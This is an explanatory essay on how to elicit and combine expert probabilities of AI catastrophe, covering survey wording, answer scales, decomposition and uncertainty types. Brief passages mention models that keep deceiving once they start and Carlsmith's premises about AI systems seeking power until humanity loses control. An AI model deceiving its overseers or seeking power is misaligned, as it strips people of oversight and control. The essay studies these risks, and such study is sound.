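# Eliciting and combining expert uncertainty about AI catastrophe

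## What a single probability of AI catastrophe leaves out

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject for their judgement, usually in numbers, when there is too little data to calculate an answer. Nuclear regulators and volcanologists have relied on it for decades. Researchers now use it to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning a very large harm caused by AI. Definitions differ between studies. Some organisers ask about the death of everyone or almost everyone, some about the death of a tenth of humanity, and some include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

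Most experts answer with a point estimate, a single probability with no statement of how firm it is. This is popularly known as p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community devoted to reasoning well, and became widely known in 2023. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and lists figures from well-known people: 10–25% for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and more than 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. But Amodei's 25%, as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies.

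### What kind of number it is

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects AI catastrophe rather than a measured frequency. The Cosmos Institute essay contrasts this with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so a researcher who says "10%" is reporting a personal expectation based on the arguments and evidence they know.

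Under the theory of subjective probability, a person's probabilities only have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives a catastrophe a probability of 10% must give its absence 90%, and cannot give extinction a higher probability than a class of disasters that includes it. Two people can both meet these requirements while one gives catastrophe a probability of 1% and the other 95%.

Such numbers can still be informative. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the best forecasters regularly put probabilities on one-off political events, and that events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. This match is called calibration. An oil trader would do better using those forecasters' numbers than random ones. But forecasters earn this record on questions that resolve soon and resemble earlier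 questions, so a good record on elections and impeachments is weak evidence of skill at judging something that has never happened.

### Randomness and ignorance

A person can be unsure what will happen for two different reasons. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die that is about to be rolled. An observer has seen one face with a star and two blank faces, but hasn't seen the other three.

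The observer can see one starred face and two blank ones, while the other three faces are hidden. They can be 1/6 (about 17%) confident that a star will come up, because they know that one of the six faces has a star. The degree to which a star is possible is 4/6 (about 67%), because all three hidden faces might have stars too. An observer who assumes the hidden faces are like the visible ones will put the likelihood of a star at 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

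All three answers are reasonable, and the three questions sound much the same in ordinary speech. But the answer of 1/3 requires an assumption that the other two do not. An observer with the same evidence who instead gave each hidden face an even chance of carrying a star would answer 5/12, or about 42%.

The observer is uncertain about the outcome both because the roll is random and because some faces are hidden. Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Turning the die over would remove the epistemic uncertainty, and the observer would then know whether the chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. The aleatoric uncertainty would remain, because inspecting the die can't show which face will land upwards.

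Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly the hidden-face kind. Experimenters can measure some frequencies. In one study Lohn cites, models that had begun to deceive kept deceiving 85% of the time. But that figure can't be used to predict when a model in real use would start deceiving, or how governments and companies would react if it did. Those are hidden faces, and a probability of catastrophe has to include guesses about them.

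### The answers people give

In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and the wider study of existential risk estimated the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power over its own future before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The respondents were about to attend a summit on existential risk, so most had presumably already concluded that the danger was serious enough to work on. The question also didn't specify a cause, so extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic would count.

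Many discussions still cite two figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 people forecast long-run dangers, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, people with a top record of accuracy on past short-term questions. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000. The figures are now out of date, because the forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

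Opinion may well have moved, but the more than sixtyfold difference between the 25% and the 0.38% can't show that it has, because the organisers of the two surveys asked different people about different events.

In September 2026 numbers like these reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's reply, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and reports Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. In the other Axios article, the reporters suggest that much of the shock came from people inside and outside AI laboratories understanding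 such numbers differently. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside compare it with a 10% chance that a plane will crash, a risk that would keep anyone from boarding.

The deadline also changed. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, but Shendruk, after quoting the post, restates the estimate as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. Caveats are lost just as easily. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable", which is much easier to repeat than the caveat he then added, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

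### Three faults of a point estimate

**It changes with the form of the question.** Some of this variation is legitimate, because different questions should get different answers, but a newspaper could report any of the figures below as "p(doom)". The tournament's experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 12% that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by then. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%. Estimates also change with assumptions about the future. In a follow-up survey, Hadshar and the institute report medians for extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, has arrived by 2070. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question also dropped the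 tournament's definition of extinction, so the assumption may not account for the whole rise.

Other changes in people's answers are harder to justify. A framing effect is a change caused by how a question is worded when its meaning stays the same, and researchers have found one even between asking for a percentage and asking for "1 in X". Everyday wording probably changes answers too. In conversation, people treat "How likely is it?" and "How certain are you that it will happen?" as the same question, but for the die they lead to answers of 1/3 and 1/6.

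**A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it.** Alexander, who defends plain probabilities, gives three cases in which the chance of heads is 50%: a fair coin, a coin that the observer suspects is biased without knowing which way, and an unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has divided into two groups, calling one of them "heads" without saying which. The observer knows a great deal in the first case and almost nothing in the last. Alexander doesn't consider this a flaw, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much knowledge lies behind it can ask. That is reasonable in conversation but works less well for a published survey, where the reader has no one to ask and the organisers did not ask respondents how much they knew.

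Lohn shows how far apart two identical answers can be. Suppose that each expert divides a total of 1 between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. One expert assigns 0.25 for, 0.75 against and nothing to ignorance. Another assigns 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 to ignorance. Lohn computes the probability from the evidence alone, as the share of it that favours catastrophe:

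probability = for ÷ (for + against)

The result is 25% in both cases, although the first expert thinks the matter is well understood and the second has hardly any evidence, which happens to lean three to one against. The formula is a convention. If the second expert instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, as the observer did with the hidden faces to reach 5/12, their probability would be almost 50%. A point estimate therefore depends on the convention used as well as on what the expert knows, and it doesn't show how much evidence the expert has.

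**Different disagreements look alike.** In an earlier study, a sceptical group put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold gap. Lohn shows that such a gap can arise even if both groups agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is. For example, both might assign 0.0005 to evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics get 0.1% if they assign 0.4995 to evidence against it and 0.5 to ignorance. The concerned group gets 25% if it assigns 0.0015 to evidence against it and 0.998 to ignorance. The groups would then differ only about the case against catastrophe and how much they know.

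This is only arithmetic, because nobody asked the two groups to divide up their judgements. Their stated reasons suggest that they did differ over the case for catastrophe. Members of the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics held that sweeping changes tend to come slowly. But the concerned group was also more willing to trust long chains of theoretical argument, which looks more like a difference over how to treat ignorance. A reader who saw only the figures 0.1% and 25% could not work out any of these differences.

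A disagreement artefact is a difference between experts' numbers that comes from the question or the method rather than from their views of the world. The February 2026 survey probably contains several. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of humanity permanently losing power, and added that this might not be a bad future. Another decided not to count a future in which today's kind of human is gone but human preferences still carry weight. Two people with the same expectations for the coming century could have given very different numbers because they read one phrase differently.

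### Whether to use such probabilities at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use these numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does, but AI has never caused an extinction and no past event is similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know the physics that links size to frequency, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

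An ordinary track record provides very little evidence about whether a forecaster's 1% should have been 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always reports the true probability of an event, while the other also knows it but never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that an examiner would need something like a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring formula, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster outscore the second. The figures are so large partly because few of the events in their set-up are rare, but the underlying concern is sound.

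Their conclusion rests on political legitimacy as well as statistics. They argue that a government owes people a good reason for restricting what they may do, and that "an expert felt it was 10%" is a poor one. They don't object to forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions. But they say governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also say governments should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk.

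Molly Hickman, who has worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, identifies a weakness in that advice. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that everyone who recommends a policy makes claims about the future, and that critics of probabilities merely make theirs in vaguer language. Hickman's example, the word "negligible", is a little unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor use it only in an "even if" clause. A better example is "likely to increase the risk", which is a judgement of probability about AI catastrophe made without past cases or a theory. Hickman asks how large the increase would be. A reader commented on the original essay that, if the risk is so uncertain, it is odd to require that a policy help when the risk is negligible without also requiring that it help when the risk is high.

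The essay from the Cosmos Institute sides with the critics. It points out that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability of the next pandemic. They spread money over several approaches, prefer cheap, reversible steps, and set thresholds of observable harm for doing more. This is true, but someone still has to decide how much to spend and where to set the thresholds. Those decisions require some view of how likely the harm is, and stating that view at least lets other people criticize it.

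The reply shows that a decision needs some judgement of likelihood, and that an open judgement is better than a hidden one. It doesn't make the judgement accurate or show that it should be a single number. People can also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered a p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism about technology. They would have wanted a figure about a thousand times smaller to count as optimistic.

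How much a probability estimate matters depends on how people use it. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, relays an argument from Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who left mathematical research to work on AI safety. Tsimerman reasons that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. The multiplication is correct, but a cut of 0.001% would save only about eighty thousand, and no one can measure which of the two cuts is the real one. Someone choosing a career can perhaps accept that uncertainty, but a ministry comparing programmes would want to know what the 0.1% is based on.

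The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor ask that forecasts come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind them. Hickman, answering a comment, concedes that point forecasts are not a good way for people to explain their models of the world. The practical problem is how to elicit more from an expert than a single probability.

### An invented panel

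In a hypothetical panel, five experts estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. The median is 5% and the mean is 11.2%, so even the headline figure depends on the formula used to combine the estimates.

The organiser's question didn't specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe or by what date it must happen. A may have been thinking of extinction by 2050, and E of a tenth of humanity dying at any time this century. C may have studied the matter for years, or may have written 5% because it felt small without being dismissive. D and E may disagree about AI, or only about how to account for what neither of them knows when choosing a probability.

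The organiser could ask this invented panel for answers in any of three formats. With a point estimate, each expert gives a single probability. With a credal interval, each expert gives a lower and an upper probability without choosing a number between them. With a belief function, each expert separately records the support for a catastrophe, the support against it and the part left to ignorance. The organiser then uses these to calculate a lower figure, called Belief, and an upper figure, called Plausibility.

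## Define the event, the date and the conditions

The organiser of the invented panel did not specify the deadline or the size of the harm, and two recent surveys show how much those choices can matter. In both, AI experts gave probabilities for the years to 2030. In one, the mean probability of a catastrophe from a single kind of AI risk was as high as 21.5%. In the other, the median expert gave 1% if AI advances rapidly and 0.08% if slowly.

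### What counts as a catastrophe

The 21.5% comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. It ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The organisers listed 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated only the ones they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

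An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments added no new precautions against AI risks. The 21.5% estimate was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design.

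The lower figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute regularly puts new questions to this panel of AI experts, as well as to superforecasters and members of the public. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a catastrophe meant an event directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is roughly 800 million people, or 800 times the Delphi study's threshold. Financial losses don't count, however large.

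The $100 billion threshold is low by comparison. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it when a pilot test showed that some risks already do more damage than that every year. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025 alone. At that rate, an expert who added up losses over five years could reach $100 billion from cybercrime, though AI is not behind all of it. An expert who thought only of deaths would have applied a much higher threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, and that the kinds are not equivalent: a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also omits losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where catastrophic begins.

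The cleanest evidence on thresholds comes from wave 9, where the same panel forecast both a catastrophe and a far smaller event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress.

The threshold can't explain the whole gap between the two studies, though. LEAP's smaller event needs only 50 deaths, or the same $100 billion, and any kind of AI failure can cause it. Assuming that it happens, LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which works out at about 15% overall (or 25%, if they meant the one in four as an overall chance). Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to one kind of risk by 2030. Part of the remaining difference must come from who answered and how. Some of the Delphi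 experts had volunteered through a public form, and all of them were rating their own specialities. Their study also counted harms to rights and democracy, and reported means, which a few high answers can pull up.

A reader also cannot combine the 18 risks into one probability of catastrophe. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they tended to happen together, the chance of at least one could be as low as the highest estimate for any single risk, 21.5%. The organisers did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

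### What the expert is told to assume

Wave 9 asked about the larger catastrophe under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These were the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe by the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
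|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's summary of a roughly fivefold increase in risk is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. The date matters about as much as the scenario. With rapid progress, the median rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100.

The table does not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 2100 from 10% to 2%. Forecasters did argue that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But someone imagining rapid progress may also picture fiercer competition between companies, or weaker governments, and a policy that slowed the technology would not necessarily change those.

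A vague condition brings back the ambiguity the organiser was trying to remove. In their second scenario, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks, and the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. They kept the description short because a more specific one, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. They say that different experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

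Conditional answers also leave out how likely each condition is. To get an overall probability, an organiser has to multiply the answer for each scenario by that scenario's probability and add up the results. LEAP's first report did not supply those probabilities, although it appeared to.

### A share of votes is not a probability

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported forecasts from a panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP. The experts predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The original text described their average answers, 23% for rapid AI progress and 28% for slow progress, as the chances of each scenario by 2030.

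Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes doesn't reveal a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The panel's answers are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and trusts every panellist to judge correctly whether it happened. Averaged over both outcomes, that expert's forecast is that 25% of the votes will go to "rapid". Another expert, who is sure that progress won't be rapid but thinks a quarter of the panel will say it was, also answers 25%.

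By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer doesn't replace the expert's own probability of the rapid scenario, which organisers need to ask for separately if they want it too.

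Bouchard also complained that the three scenarios had no option below "slow", which already included household robots that can unload a dishwasher. Murphy replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, and that some panellists believed the slow scenario had already come true. But if one expert thinks a scenario describes the present and another finds it ambitious for 2030, a forecast "assuming slow progress" means different things to them.

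### The same event in different words

An organiser can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to people at random. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, does this in its surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

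| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second event, extinction through losing control of AI, is one of several ways the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate is twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions on average. The difference looks like a framing effect in which naming a mechanism makes the outcome seem more likely.

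But the doubling exaggerates the difference between the two wordings. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. Here that share rose from 47% to 51%. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in ten. The same wordings also had medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although those groups had only 149 and 162 people. The median understated the effect of the 100-year limit. It didn't change, even though the share answering 10% or more fell by six points, as it should with a deadline.

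The survey's timing questions were far more sensitive to wording. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues call this surprising, because occupations consist of tasks. They note, however, that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the one about occupations came after questions on particular jobs. Answers also depended on how the date was asked for. When people were asked in what year the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task would reach 50%, they put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

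Critics of the survey have concentrated on its extinction questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that framing a question this way inherently promotes an alarmist view. Researchers who are worried about the risk may also be more likely to respond. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a hypothetical example. If about 20% of researchers gave extinction a 10% chance, and people concerned about the risk were three times as likely to respond as others, that share would appear as 40% in the survey.

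Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods answers the second objection well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 15% of those contacted took part. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken part because the danger worried them, and their median was still 5%.

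The criticism about framing is harder to dismiss. All three wordings mention human extinction, so comparing them can't show how mentioning it affects the answers. Grace also concedes that it isn't clear how the 5% divides between literal extinction and permanent disempowerment, and that some respondents wrote in about outcomes other than extinction. The survey therefore supports the claim that the median AI researcher gave at least a 5% chance to some outcome in this broad class, but not the claim that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction".

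Another survey would not be comparable even if it copied the question word for word, and few do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose mean answer to an adapted version of the first wording was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers. Nobody can say how much each of four differences contributed to the gap: the audience had chosen to attend a debate on the subject, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded", people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years of AI progress had gone by.

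AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and has now published the results, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

### Splitting the event into steps

Instead of asking for the probability of a catastrophe directly, an organiser can break it into steps, ask about each and multiply. This is called decomposition. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which considers one type of catastrophe before 2070. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

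1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act on their plans and understand their own position in the world (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that do (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
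5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Long chains have a reputation for producing estimates that are too low. Someone who gives each of six steps 80%, which feels fairly confident, ends up at 26%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him 50% at each stage, which came to about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. The mechanisms Yudkowsky describes are plausible, though one bad forecast proves little. People hesitate to give any step 98%, and they forget that the fifth step is more likely if the first four have happened. A single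 chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

Carlsmith accepts that splitting the argument into premises can bias people's estimates downwards. He suggests that readers compare the product of their probabilities with their overall judgement and with the results of versions that have fewer premises, then revise whichever they trust less. Splitting up the argument also shows where people disagree, which a single number can't do. But it doesn't make them agree, and Carlsmith's reviewers gave totals ranging from well below 1% to more than 77%.

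Splitting an event into alternatives, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to raise the probability people give it. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a description that spells out the possibilities brings more of them to mind. In one of their experiments, students put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%.

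Unpacking may explain why the AI researchers gave a higher median when the question mentioned loss of control. It could also have raised the Delphi study's estimates, since each of its 24 risks came with a description of how the harm would arise. Spelling out the alternatives to a catastrophe should lower estimates, and there is weak evidence of this in the AI Impacts survey. In another question, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first extinction wording, even though "extremely bad" is if anything the broader category and respondents were told to assume that such AI will exist.

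#### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Decomposition becomes harder to interpret when nobody is sure of the probability of each step. Take a catastrophe that needs three steps. Each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, the two are equally likely, and the steps are independent. That makes eight equally likely cases:

| Steps at 90% | Number of cases | Risk of catastrophe in each |
|---|---|---|
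| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |

Half the cases have a risk below 1%, but the mean risk is 12.5%. Nearly three-quarters of that mean comes from the one case where all three steps are likely.

*"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), an essay published under the name Froolow, applies similar reasoning to Carlsmith's steps. Froolow asked people interested in AI risk to estimate each step, then multiplied random combinations of their answers to see how widely the results varied. More than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%. Froolow's headline figure, about 1.6%, is an average that gives the highest-risk worlds less weight than an ordinary mean does.

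Most of the possible worlds may indeed be fairly safe, and this matters if research can reveal which one is real. In the three-step example, people could relax in half of the eight cases and would want to take drastic action in one. But until they find out which case they are in, their chance of catastrophe is 12.5%. The average comparable to Froolow's is about 3% here, and anyone who planned around it would be ignoring most of the risk.

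The result also depends on the steps being independent. If all three were at 10% together or at 90% together, half the cases would still be below 1%, but the mean would be 36.5%. Such links are likely with AI. If it is hard to build systems that don't seek power, it will probably also be hard to stop the ones that do. Drawing each step's probability separately from a pool of different people's answers breaks those links and makes the average risk look smaller than if each person's answers were kept together.

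### A checklist for the question

The organiser of the invented panel could now ask: "What is the probability that, before the end of 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years?" Suppose that the five experts answer again and keep to 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The organiser then knows that different thresholds and deadlines are not behind the gap, though "directly" still needs a definition. Before sending out a question like this, an organiser should check these points:

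- Put a number on the harm. If money or political harm can also count, ask about each separately from deaths.
- Say whether harms add up over the period or must come from one event, and make sure that no possible outcome falls between two levels.
- Say what makes AI the cause. Does a war count if one side used AI to plan it?
- Decide whether a future counts in which people survive but permanently lose control, and give it its own question.
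- Give a start date and an end date, and ask about at least two end dates.
- Describe each assumed scenario so that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened. Ask how likely it is as well as what would follow from it.
- Ask for the expert's own probability. If a question about what other people will say is useful for scoring, add it separately.
- When splitting the event into steps, remind the expert at each one which earlier steps to assume. Ask for the overall probability too, and show the expert any mismatch.
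- Keep each expert's answers to the steps together.
- Have a few people think aloud while answering a draft. Both AI Impacts and the Delphi team did this, and the Delphi team changed its thresholds as a result.
- Give at least two wordings to random halves of the group, and publish the exact text of each with the results. With only five experts this can't separate wording from opinion, so test the wordings on a larger group first.

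## Choose an answer scale that works for small probabilities

Rewording a question can double the median answer, as the AI Impacts survey suggests, but changing the answer scale can change it far more. The Forecasting Research Institute put the extinction questions from its 2022 tournament to 912 college graduates, first in percentages. Their median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The institute then gave the same sample a list of ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). After reading the list, people filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median for AI was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell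 from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The scale and the examples changed together, so nobody can tell from this survey which caused the drop. The graduates were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken a list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

A few confused respondents can't explain this result, because the graduates' median answer fell to a tiny number, so at least half of them must have given tiny numbers. A few respondents do sometimes explain results in this kind of research. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely once they learned the probability of each route to it, and found that a small subset of people with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect.

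Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about the cause. One blamed the scale, because people see "1 in X" used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. Another expected the examples to matter more and proposed swapping them, so that some people would answer in percentages after seeing rare events (0.0003% for lightning) and others in "1 in X" after seeing common ones (1 in 6 for a die). If an organiser added the two remaining combinations and had each person answer only once, comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the examples.

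In September 2024, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (episode *#200*) that it had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, but might. One of the tournament's organisers, replying to the comments, guessed that both groups' answers would change less than the public's, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be very large. If the experts' 3% fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 33,000.

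### Why answers move with the scale

**Anchoring** is the tendency of estimates to drift towards numbers that the person has just seen. The percentages that come to mind most easily run from 1 to 99, while the graduates' list included odds of one in millions. Karger describes a follow-up in which the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents then chose the lowest number left. They may have been poor judges of small probabilities, or they may have used that number to mean "very unlikely". Either way, their answers depended on the list, and we have no more reason to take 1 in 30 million as the public's real view than 2%.

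Examples can also inform people. During the podcast, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed the answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure for stings is about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's answer to one question. Lightning is also a fair guide to stings, since both kill a few people every year, but nothing on such a list resembles an AI catastrophe in that way.

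Whole percentages leave no option between 0 and 1%, so someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance must either call it impossible or overstate its probability a hundredfold. The Delphi experts who spread 100 points over five levels of harm faced the same choice if they kept to whole points. People also favour round figures such as 1%, 5% and 10%, as the AI Impacts medians showed. But rounding alone can't explain the graduates' answers. Their median was 2%, whereas someone who believed the chance was 1 in 30 million and only rounded it would have written 0 or 1%.

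Some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. The evidence for this in AI surveys is indirect. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that an argument for explosive technological progress was broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance (41–60%)" in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the field changed rapidly over those years. Researchers may have held a steady opinion, or many may have been declining to give one. The habit matters most when answers are averaged. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth writes 50% for "don't know", the mean is 5.9%, almost six times the estimate of everyone who had an opinion. A separate "don't know" box is easy to add and prevents this.

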